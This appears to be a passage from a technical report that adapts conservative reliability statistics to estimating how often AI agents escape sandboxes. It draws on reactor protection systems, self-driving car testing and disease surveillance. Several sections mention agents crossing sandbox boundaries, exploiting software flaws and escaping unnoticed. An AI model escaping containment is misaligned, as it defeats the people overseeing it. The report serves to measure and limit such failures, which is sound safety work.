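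Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that multiplication is legitimate if one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For Sizewell B, A would be the primary system, with its roughly 100,000 lines of code, and B the hardwired secondary. Both can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then:

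chance that both fail ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect.

Multiplying the two probabilities requires A's failure and B's imperfection to be independent. This is plausible because A's failure is an event on a particular demand, while B's imperfection is a fixed property of B that is the same on every demand. For someone who already knows both probabilities, learning that B has a fault gives no information about whether A will fail this time. If A has a pfd of 10^-3 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the product is 10^-5.

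#### The conditions

The bound covers only demands that both channels can handle. The minister's description of Sizewell B implies that for the rarest faults the plant relied on the primary system alone. For those faults the relevant figure is the primary system's 10^-3, however good the secondary is.

Perfection must mean the absence of the dangerous failure. A valid proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence of this, but the specification could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the danger with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor did what its designers had specified and triggered an automatic reset. The pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they struggled to recover.

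The channels must also share as little as possible. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the designers had set the warning computer to suppress that device's alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the loss of both fuel control and the alarm to a single mistake about how to judge whether a fuel-control computer was working properly.

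Finally, the product is a valid bound if both probabilities are known, but in practice an assessor is unsure of both, and the uncertainties may be linked. For example, a failure of A in testing may suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby give all such shared causes a single probability, C, and assume that if one is present, both channels are certain to fail. The bound becomes approximately C + (pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect). In their example C is 10^-5, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes, and the total is 2 × 10^-5. If engineers improved both channels to 10^-4, the product would drop to 10^-8, but the total would still be just above 10^-5. Further work on either channel would barely reduce it, because nearly all of the total would come from C.

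Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating C. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10^-4, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10^-4. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, however the two are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-8. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". By the formula x + y − xy, however, a 15% doubt about a pfd of 10^-8 still allows a chance of failure on the next demand of up to 15%, unless other evidence rules that out.

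#### A sandbox as the second channel

AI containment has a similar structure if an escape needs both an agent that takes a step across the boundary and a sandbox with a hole in it. Suppose agents take such a step in one run in 1,000 and the sandbox has a 1% chance of having a hole. The chance of an escape in any one run is then at most one in 100,000. Over a million runs in the same sandbox, the average is at most ten escapes, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of as many as 1,000.

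The independence that holds for reactors may fail here. Demands on a reactor protection system come from the plant and do not depend on whether the secondary system has a fault. An agent, however, may try to escape more often, or more cleverly, once it has found signs of a hole. A rate measured in a sealed sandbox would then be too low for one with a hole, and the product would no longer be a safe bound. The rate also has to include agents that are not trying to escape. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so ordinary work on the exercise could take them across a boundary that was already open.

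### Where the probability of perfection comes from

The main objection to these methods is that θ rests on expert judgement, and the results depend heavily on it. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the worst-case chance of failing in a second run of equal length from about 3% to 17%. Strigini and Povyakalo themselves explain why such judgements deserve suspicion. Research finds that people estimate probabilities well when they do it often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns their true pfd. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and say they chose 1% for their example to be cautious.

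One reply is that regulators already rely on judgement when they accept critical software largely because its developers followed methods intended to prevent faults. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that there is no scientific basis for turning this evidence into a particular pfd, but that it does bear directly on whether the software is free of faults. Stating θ also lets others see how much the conclusion depends on it. These are good reasons to state θ, but they do not make it accurate. There is also no established alternative that avoids judgement. A research report from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

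In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test such judgements. It would check whether assessors' confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation, and would give assessors some of the feedback that forecasters get. It would need many programs, because a single program that never fails is about as consistent with a θ of 0.6 as with a θ of 0.95.

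A more direct reply is to estimate θ from earlier products of the same process. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats a development process as a source of programs, some perfect and some not. The probability of perfection is the long-run share of the process's programs that are perfect, and the record of its past products is evidence about that share.

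The paper's simplest example makes the admittedly unrealistic assumption that every imperfect program has a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of programs are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. If ten earlier products have each passed 10,000 demands, these doubts fall to 2.1% and 7.1%. With 50 such products, they fall to 0.05% and 5.3%. Increasing the demands to a million for each of the ten products leaves the doubts at 2.1% and 7.1%, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed nearly every imperfect program. In the worst case, an assessor who states only one of the two beliefs learns nothing from these results.

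This reply is strong in principle, but it requires many similar products from one process, which the nuclear industry lacks. Nobody can know for certain, either, that an earlier product was perfect rather than very reliable. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace the pfd of zero with a value close to it and repeat the worst-case calculation. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, similarly extend the two-channel argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". A single failure would still disprove a claim of strict perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit of the method, since engineers would respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product and looking for the fault.

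AI developers may be better placed than reactor builders to estimate θ in this way, at least for simple properties of a sandbox. They can set up many sandboxes by the same procedure and check directly whether each has an open internet connection, without waiting for an agent to find it. If inspectors checked 300 sandboxes chosen at random and found none open, the rule of three would put the share of open ones below 1% at 95% confidence. The 1% in the two-channel calculation would then come from data instead of opinion. However, the inspection would cover only the kinds of hole that the inspectors knew how to look for, and so would miss an unknown software flaw of the sort that OpenAI's agents exploited.

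## What self-driving cars show about new versions, related tests and observed failures

Reactor engineers can test one fixed system and require it to pass every test. Developers of self-driving cars update their software during road testing, drive many miles under similar conditions, and sometimes have accidents. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to handle each of these problems, all of which also arise with AI agents.

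### How many miles without a death

Self-driving cars are usually judged against human drivers. Fortune (2016) reports 32,028 deaths over about 3 trillion miles in the United States in 2013, or slightly more than one per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least this safe. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three shows that 95% confidence requires 3/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

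The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published their study in 2016. The study concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required, so test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. By 2020, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of the 275 million.

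The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, added this knowledge with the same conservative formula that gives an assessor's lowest confidence in a reactor protection system. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor might believe this because the car has a simple safety subsystem that brings it to a stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

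The first assessor needs so few miles because, before the test, they already give the claim at least a 90% chance of being true. The 69 million miles only halve the remaining doubt. By the same formula, an assessor who is less than about 49% sure of the engineering goal needs more miles than RAND's 275 million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved how to justify such strong beliefs about self-driving cars. Their method is more practical for modest targets. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% sure of the goal needs fewer than 1,000 miles.

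### New versions and new cities

These figures apply to a car that does not change. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. To use an old record, an assessor needs some confidence that the new version, or the new place of use, is no worse than the old one. This is never certain, so the assessor gives it a probability, φ.

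Many kinds of evidence can support this belief. Engineers may have removed known defects, added a safety monitor, built the new version by better methods, or tested it under harsher conditions than it will meet in use.

Evidence that a new version is at least as good as the old one varies in strength. If engineers add a working monitor and change nothing else, the new version can fail only on demands where the old version would also have failed, so it is no worse, whatever the old version's failure rate was. Better development methods are weaker evidence because they improve products only on average, and an old version that turned out unusually well may still be better than its successor. A long record without failures suggests that the old version did turn out unusually well, so it can weaken the case that the new one is as good.

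In their 2020 extension of the method, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much road testing a new version needs at different values of φ. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for the assessor who began 90% sure that it met the goal. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse (φ = 1), B needs no road testing. At φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million miles without a death. At φ = 0.8, it needs about 170 million, far more than A needed with no earlier record. B can need more than A because the assessor began with a strong belief about A's own safety but has stated only a comparison for B.

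The worst case behind these figures is that A is almost perfectly safe while B just misses the target. A clean record for A, however long, is not evidence against this possibility. At φ = 0.99, the formula gives about 98.8% confidence in B after A has driven a billion miles without a death, even if B has not driven at all. If A drives 50 billion miles without a death, confidence in B drops to 28%. A car that only just met the engineering goal would probably have caused about five deaths over that distance, so A must be much better than the goal. Under the assessor's stated beliefs, that is exactly the case in which B could be inadequate.

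Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this worst case absurd, because experience would not typically support it. An assessor can exclude it only by naming the evidence against it. Without such evidence, an old record has limited value. In one example, the target is one death per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% sure that each version is 100 times better than that. A single version assessed alone would need 75.5 million miles for 95% confidence. If the assessor is also 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old one has driven 75.5 million miles, the new one needs about 51 million. The old record is most useful at 460 million miles, and additional miles beyond that lower confidence.

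A trend of improvement is also weak evidence about the latest version. During road tests, a human driver can take over from the software, which the industry calls a disengagement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and estimated that the car would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. The latest update may have broken the trend, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. The number of disengagements also depends on the human drivers, who may become less alert as the software improves.

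For AI containment, it is harder to believe that a new version is no worse when the model changes than when the sandbox does. A more capable model may find a hole that its predecessor missed, so a developer cannot carry over the old record just because the new model is generally better. Adding a second barrier around an unchanged sandbox is more like adding a monitor to a car, and supports a strong claim that containment is no worse if the model stays the same. Tests in which agents were told to escape may also support a claim about ordinary use, provided ordinary use gives agents no tools or opportunities that the tests lacked.

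### Expanding operation in steps

A developer who cannot justify a claim about a system's whole life may still be able to justify one about its next few months. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how early operation without accidents can justify a larger amount of later operation. The paper applies Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case bound on future survival and defines a perfect car as one with no design fault that could cause an accident.

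With a 92% probability of perfection, the assessor can be 95% confident of no accident over five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without an accident support this confidence for the next ten. A growing fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its present value after √6, or about 2.45, times the elapsed time. One year without an accident therefore supports only about 1.45 more years. Five years would support about 7.2 more, or 5.8 if the factory doubles its output at the end of those five years.

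The bound weakens as predictions get longer, so the method is best suited to small steps. To be 95% confident of no failures in 100 times as much operation as in the past, the assessor must start out about 95% sure that the system is perfect. If the prediction covers only one fifth as much operation as in the past, starting out 50% sure is enough.

The calculation also requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this may hold for vehicles doing limited tasks in a mine or a factory. For cars sold to the public, the calculation would apply only between upgrades, unless the developer could show that the upgrades did not reduce safety.

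Use of AI agents may grow faster than a factory can add cars. If the number of runs doubles at regular intervals, the total so far doubles too, and reaches six times its present value after about 2.6 doublings. With a doubling every three months, a clean record would support just under eight months of further use at 95% confidence, and this period would never get longer. The developer would probably replace the model before the period ended.

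### Tests that share a hidden condition

All the calculations so far treat each mile or demand as independent of the others. But a car that enters difficult conditions may make several mistakes in a row. Successes can also cluster, for example if all the tests are easier than real operation or if the oracle misses the same kind of failure every time.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns. One is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), x, and the other is the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is greater than x, failures and successes tend to cluster. The chance of passing n tests is:

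(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

With λ = x, this reduces to the usual (1 − x)^n. With λ = 1, it is 1 − x however large n is, because every test has the same outcome as the first. The whole campaign then gives no more evidence than a single test, and a system with a pfd just above 10^-4 passes all n tests with a probability of about 0.9999.

The assessor's doubt about independence therefore limits what testing can achieve. In a companion paper, Salako and Zhao consider the assessor who is 70% sure that a reactor protection system has no faults. Suppose this assessor also gives a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated. In the worst case, that 5% belongs to a system that just misses the target and whose tests all have the same outcome. The lowest confidence in a pfd of p after n clean tests is then:

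0.7 / [0.7 + 0.05(1 − p) + 0.25(1 − p)^n].

The last term in the denominator shrinks as the tests accumulate, but the middle one does not. For a target of 10^-4, the formula gives these numbers of failure-free tests:

| Confidence required | Tests needed if surely independent | Tests needed with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,500 | 22,000 |
| 93% | 17,400 | 45,300 |
| 95% | 21,000 | unattainable |
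| 99% | 37,500 | unattainable |

Confidence can never exceed 93.3%. To make 99% attainable, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt about independence from 5% to about 0.7%, which would require evidence other than more clean tests.

The result is worse if the assessor cannot give any probability to the system having no faults. In another example, the assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is at most 10^-5 and wants to claim 10^-4. With the same 5% doubt, confidence rises to about 90% after 36,000 clean tests, then falls to 9% after 500,000. A system with a pfd of 10^-5 would probably have failed about five times in 500,000 independent tests, so a record without failures begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal them. This decline depends on the worst case, in which the good system is no better than the assessor's stated bound of 10^-5, but it gives an assessor a reason to check the tests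 when a long record contains no failures.

The possibility that failures and successes alternate has almost no effect on these results, because a long run of successes soon makes alternation implausible. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model is simple. It relates each test only to the one before, and it cannot represent a software update or a danger that returns at certain times of year.

Copies of one AI model often run with the same tools and sandbox settings, so their outcomes may be correlated in this way. AI developers have so many runs that confidence would quickly reach its ceiling. After that, they could raise it only by reducing the doubt about whether the runs are independent. They can do this by spreading runs over sandboxes that different people configured separately, and by inspecting the settings directly.

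### After a failure

Under the assumptions of the rule of three, one failure in n demands raises the ordinary 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability moderately, from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A car that has caused one death would therefore need to drive about 435 million miles, instead of 275 million with no deaths, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

A death increases the required mileage much more for an assessor who was relying on a strong prior belief. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.56 billion miles with one. They assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10^-15 per mile, because parts such as tyres can always fail. In the worst case, a car that meets the engineering goal has exactly this rate. Such a car would almost never cause a death in 1.56 billion miles,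 so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor could justify raising the lower limit to 10^-11, the requirement would drop to about 710 million miles. The requirement after a failure therefore depends on how safe a good car could realistically be, which made no difference for a clean record.

The required mileage stays high when more failures occur. To support a claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, over which such a car would cause about 43 deaths. With that many deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles.

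#### When no later record is enough

With some prior beliefs, confidence cannot recover at all after a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands, given its record so far. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into ranges and gives each a probability. The calculation again assumes the worst case within each range.

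Suppose the assessor states a probability that the system is perfect, but assumes nothing about its probability of failure on demand (pfd) if it is imperfect. A failure then rules out perfection and leaves open a pfd arbitrarily close to 1, so the assessor can't guarantee any chance above zero that the system will survive the next demand. This remains true however many demands the system then handles without failing. Bishop and colleagues accept this result for the early life of a self-driving car, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming if the target was less than one accident in 100 million kilometres. They consider their method inadequate for later use, because even an acceptably safe fleet would eventually have an accident.

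An assessor can regain confidence after a failure only if they had already given some probability to the system being very reliable but imperfect. Salako and Muhammad's main example divides the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into three ranges: up to 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and anything higher. Supporting the claim that the software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands takes 46,861 demands with no failures, 52,320 with one, 75,760 with two and 245,460 with nine. With a uniform prior, it would take only 4,602 demands with no failures and 9,229 with one.

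These conservative totals are high partly because the three ranges have the probabilities that a uniform prior would give them. The assessor therefore starts with only a one in 10,000 chance that the pfd is 10^-4 or lower. An assessor with good evidence about the design would start with a much higher probability.

The limits of the ranges can matter more than their probabilities. After a failure, the worst case puts all the probability of the lowest range at a pfd of zero, where a failure is impossible, so the failure rules that range out. From a long clean run, the assessor can then conclude only that the pfd lies in the middle range, and in the worst case it lies at the top of that range. If the middle range extended to 10^-3 instead of 10^-4, the guaranteed chance of handling 46 demands could never exceed 95.5%. The assessor could then never support the 99% claim after one failure, though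 they still could without one.

The same can happen to an assessor who is very confident in the system, such as one who gives 90% probability to perfection, 9% to a pfd of up to 10^-6, and nearly all of the rest to a pfd between 10^-6 and 10^-5. Without a failure, enough testing brings the chance of handling a further 10,000 demands as close to 100% as the assessor likes. After one failure, that chance cannot exceed 90.5%, or 0.0045% if the third range extends to 10^-3.

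#### Repairs and isolated failures

Engineers normally repair the fault and start counting again from zero, which assumes that the repair worked before anyone has tested it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference. This may be too conservative if engineers can show that they removed the cause of the failure. They could then treat the repaired system as a new version that is probably no worse than the old one, and use the method for carrying over an old record. However, Salako and colleagues worked out that method for records without failures, and it has yet to be extended to an old version that failed.

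A failure can sometimes help an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In the companion paper's example of self-driving cars, this doubt eventually destroys confidence if no failure occurs. If a few isolated failures occur among very many successes, confidence can eventually approach 100%, because the failures show that the tests do not all share the same outcome. Each failure still greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it even more.

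AI developers have already had containment failures, so they cannot claim that the systems involved are perfect. They can still make claims about how often those systems fail, and they have enough runs to make these claims useful if the runs are sufficiently independent. But agents that share what they discover tend to fail in clusters, which makes it slower to regain confidence after a failure. Regaining confidence also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. If the only stated belief was that the sandbox was probably sealed, an escape leaves no belief that later clean runs could strengthen. A developer who also had good reason to think that any remaining hole would let out fewer than one run in a million could use later clean runs to rebuild some confidence.

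## How disease surveillance supports a claim of absence

The calculations for reactors and self-driving cars treat the number of failures as known. That is reasonable for road deaths, which rarely go unnoticed, but an agent could escape from a sandbox without anyone noticing. A country that wants to declare itself free of an animal disease faces the same problem. Infected animals may look healthy, tests miss some infections, and nobody can test every animal, so a country can find no cases and still have some. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

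They point out that people trying to show that they have eradicated an invasive species or a human disease face the same problem. They do not extend the comparison to AI, so the analogy with containment failures is this report's own.

### The probability of absence after a search

Let π be the probability, before a search, that the infection is absent. Let S be the system sensitivity, the probability that the whole search finds at least one case if the infection is present. Epidemiologists usually assume no false alarms, because they investigate every positive result until they confirm or reject it.

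A search can then find nothing for two reasons. The infection may be absent, which has probability π, or it may be present and the search may miss it, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − S). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of absence after a negative search is the first of these as a share of the total:

π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − S)].

*Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea in Danish dairy herds* applies this form of the formula to a cattle virus.

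If π and S are both 0.9, the probability of absence rises from 90% to 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. If S is zero because the search cannot detect that kind of failure, the probability stays at 90%, however much material the search covers.

A structural argument can justify a high π before anyone searches the logs. For example, a developer may have good reason to think that a sandbox has no route to the internet. Similarly, a simple design can justify a high probability of perfection for a reactor protection system. If S is 0.9, a clean search gives 91% confidence in absence when π is 0.5 and 99% when π is 0.9.

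The World Organisation for Animal Health, formerly the OIE, lets countries rely heavily on this kind of evidence. Under the OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a country can usually claim "historical freedom" from a disease without a dedicated search if the disease has not occurred for at least 25 years. For at least the last ten years, the country must also have controlled imports, required people to report the disease, kept an early warning system running and not vaccinated against it. A country that is already free may stop searching if a risk assessment covers every identified route the disease could enter by. Both rules apply only to diseases likely to produce recognisable signs, because 25 years without a report would be weak evidence of absence if nobody would notice the infection.

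In the same code, "confidence" means S, not the probability of absence. If π is 0.1, a negative search with 95% "confidence" raises the probability of absence to 69%.

### How much infection the search should have found

Sensitivity depends on how widespread the disease is. A survey that would almost certainly detect a disease in 100 herds might easily miss it in one. Epidemiologists therefore choose a design prevalence, a low level of infection that they would expect the disease to reach if it were present at all, and calculate S for that level. They demonstrate only that the infection, if present, affects less than this share of the population.

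Suppose a share d of animals is infected and the test detects an infected animal with probability e. An animal chosen at random then tests positive with probability d × e. If n animals are tested independently, all of them test negative with probability (1 − de)^n, so

S = 1 − (1 − de)^n.

Setting S to 95% gives n ≈ 3/(de), which is the rule of three with an allowance for missed cases. If the test detects half of the infected animals, the upper bound on the prevalence doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. This correction assumes that the test misses cases at random, so it fails if the test misses every case of one strain.

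The design prevalence can greatly change how much confidence surveillance provides. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) estimated that Australia's surveillance had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 was infected, or about 199 people nationally. If one in a million was infected, or about 20 people, the chance was 0.9%. After five years without a case, the probability that Australia was free of polio was 96.9% at the higher prevalence and 56.5% at the lower one.

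The claim that no containment failure occurred is stricter than either of these, because a single failure would make it false. If there was exactly one failure, S is the chance that the search covered it multiplied by the chance that the search recognised it once covered. A search that covers 90% of runs and recognises 80% of the failures in them has an S of 72%, regardless of the number of runs.

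Some authorities have responded to this difficulty by weakening the claim. Classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and no test can detect it in a live animal. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie*, the European Union therefore no longer describes countries as free of scrapie, but as having a "negligible risk" of it.

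### The sensitivity of a whole system

In practice, surveillance combines sources that differ in quality, such as farmers' reports, slaughterhouse inspections and blood tests. Before 2007, assessors either analysed formal surveys statistically or judged the mixed evidence informally. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to quantify the mixed evidence.

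Their method represents each source as a scenario tree. The first branches divide the population into groups with different risks of infection. The next branch gives the chance that a member of the group is infected, based on the design prevalence. The remaining branches are the steps that must all succeed before anyone detects the infection. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of detecting one case by that path, and the formula for S gives the sensitivity of the whole source. If two sources with sensitivities S1 and S2 miss cases independently, their combined sensitivity is 1 − (1 − S1)(1 − S2).

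Scenario tree models have become standard in animal health surveillance. *The use of scenario tree models in support of animal health surveillance* (Delalay, Farra and colleagues) found 67 projects that had used them, covering 40 diseases. It also found that reports often left out important information and that some rested on misconceptions about sensitivity.

#### Polio in Nigeria

*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to wild poliovirus in Nigeria, where it later became known whether the virus had been eliminated. Nigeria detected no wild poliovirus for 23 months between August 2014 and June 2016, and the authorities almost declared it eliminated.

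Nigeria looked for the virus in stool samples and sewage. Clinics reported children with sudden paralysis and sent their stool samples to a laboratory. This detected an infection only if the child became paralysed, a clinic reported the case, staff collected adequate samples and the laboratory found the virus. The laboratory test worked about 97% of the time, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so clinics would have missed the other 199 even if every other step had been perfect. Sewage sampling can detect infections without symptoms, but on average only about 3% of a district's population lived near an active sampling site.

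Nightingale and colleagues set the design prevalence at one infected child in 100,000 in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. They estimated that both sources together had a 5–9% chance per month of detecting infection at that level. Even with such a low monthly chance, many months without a detection can together be good evidence that the virus is gone. At a constant 7% a month, surveillance would have a 0.93^23, or 19%, chance of missing the virus for 23 months if it were still present. Starting from even odds that the virus was gone, 23 months without a detection would raise the probability to 84%. The published estimate, which lets the sensitivity vary and allows for the virus being reintroduced, is 85%.

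In July 2016, the virus reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis linked it weakly to a virus last seen in the region in 2013, which suggests it had been spreading undetected and had not come from abroad. Conflict had made parts of the region inaccessible, but the usual measures of surveillance quality showed little sign of a problem. Most districts were reporting paralysis at ten or more times the target rate.

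Inaccessibility could have impaired both the clinics and the sewage sampling. The clinics' results alone supported a 75% probability of freedom from infection, and the sewage results alone supported 65%. The combined figure of 85% assumes that the two sources miss infections independently. If sewage sampling had missed every infection that the clinics missed, the probability would have stayed at 75%. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the two sources' sensitivities across districts, and acknowledge that dependence would make their estimate of the system's sensitivity too high.

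They regard the result as support for the method, because 85% is below the 95% that would usually justify a declaration. When Nigeria was certified free of the virus in August 2020, the model gave 98%, and no wild poliovirus of this type had been detected since 2016. But two outcomes are too few to show whether the model's probabilities are accurate. The result also depends on the design prevalence, because at a prevalence of one in 10,000 the model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, when the virus was still circulating.

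An earlier model, which Nightingale and colleagues describe, was more clearly wrong about sensitivity. Using data up to March 2015, it gave an 84% probability that the virus was gone, and a more than 99% chance that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if the virus remained. The virus did remain, but no case appeared until July 2016.

### Loss of confidence over time

An older negative search is weaker evidence of present absence, because the infection may have arrived since. If the chance of a new introduction is q per period, the probability of absence is multiplied by 1 − q before each new search.

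Baron, Vepkhvadze and colleagues (2026), in *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, calculated this loss of confidence for a viral disease of sheep and goats. Georgia and Armenia each tested about 1,600 animals a year in 2019 and 2020 and found no virus. Assuming even prior odds, a design prevalence of 5% and a 5% annual chance of introduction, the study calculated a probability of freedom from the disease of 74% in Georgia and 71% in Armenia. Sampling then stopped, and by 2024 the probability had dropped to about 60% in both countries. Georgia had an outbreak in February 2024, and the virus's genetic sequence suggested a new introduction.

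Continued searching does not bring the probability of absence to 100% either. It levels off when each negative search adds as much confidence as the chance of a new introduction removes. Setting the probability after one search equal to the probability after the next gives a ceiling, for S greater than q, of

(S − q) / [S(1 − q)].

Watkins and colleagues put the chance of polio entering Australia at about one in 360 per month. With a monthly sensitivity of 8.2%, confidence that polio was absent could not exceed 96.9%. They report that figure after five years, so another five years of the same surveillance would have added almost nothing. Australia could have raised the limit by detecting cases more reliably or making introductions rarer.

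For AI containment, q would be the chance that a change to a sandbox or its network opens a hole. Older logs are therefore weaker evidence that today's sandboxes have no holes. A claim about a period that has already ended does not weaken with time, because later changes cannot affect what happened then.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

All these results depend on the sensitivity S, which the Nigerian model had to build up from estimates of each step. A more direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant known cases and count how many the search finds. Mills, a researcher at IBM, proposed this for software in 1972. Suppose somebody plants 100 faults in a program, and testers find 80 of them along with 20 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have also found about 80% of the genuine faults. The program therefore had about 25 genuine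 faults, and about five are still undiscovered.

Planted cases are also useful when a search finds no real ones. If the testers find all 100 planted faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the share they miss, at 95% confidence. With the search's sensitivity, S, taken as 97%, a clean search raises the probability of absence from 90% to 99.7%. If they find 20 out of 20, they could still be missing up to 14%, and a clean search then raises the probability to 98.5%.

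The main weakness is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, report an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimated sensitivity too high. Andrews, in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, examined several programs with known faults and concluded that, on the data then available, faults generated by a program that makes small changes to code gave trustworthy results. This answers part of the objection, but the study could use only faults that somebody already knew about.

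The people who plant the cases may also overlook the same kinds of case as the people who designed the search. Suppose the search finds 95 of 100 planted cases, but one real case in five is of a kind that nobody thought to plant and that the search always misses. Its true sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If π is 0.9, the probability of an undetected case after a clean search is 2.6%, nearly five times the 0.6% calculated from the planted cases alone.

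Planted cases also test only the steps they pass through. If a laboratory adds known positive samples to its queue, it learns how often its test detects them, but nothing about the clinics that never sent a sample. Similarly, simulated escapes planted in a set of AI transcripts would test the search but not the logging.

### Comparing two searches

If nobody can plant realistic cases, investigators can compare two independent searches of the same material. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. In software inspection, the faults that the first inspector finds serve as the marked animals.

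Suppose the first inspector finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including ten that the first also found. This suggests that the first inspector's sensitivity is about two thirds (10/15), so the total number of faults is about 30. The two inspectors found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. In general, if the inspectors find n1 and n2 faults, with m in common, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

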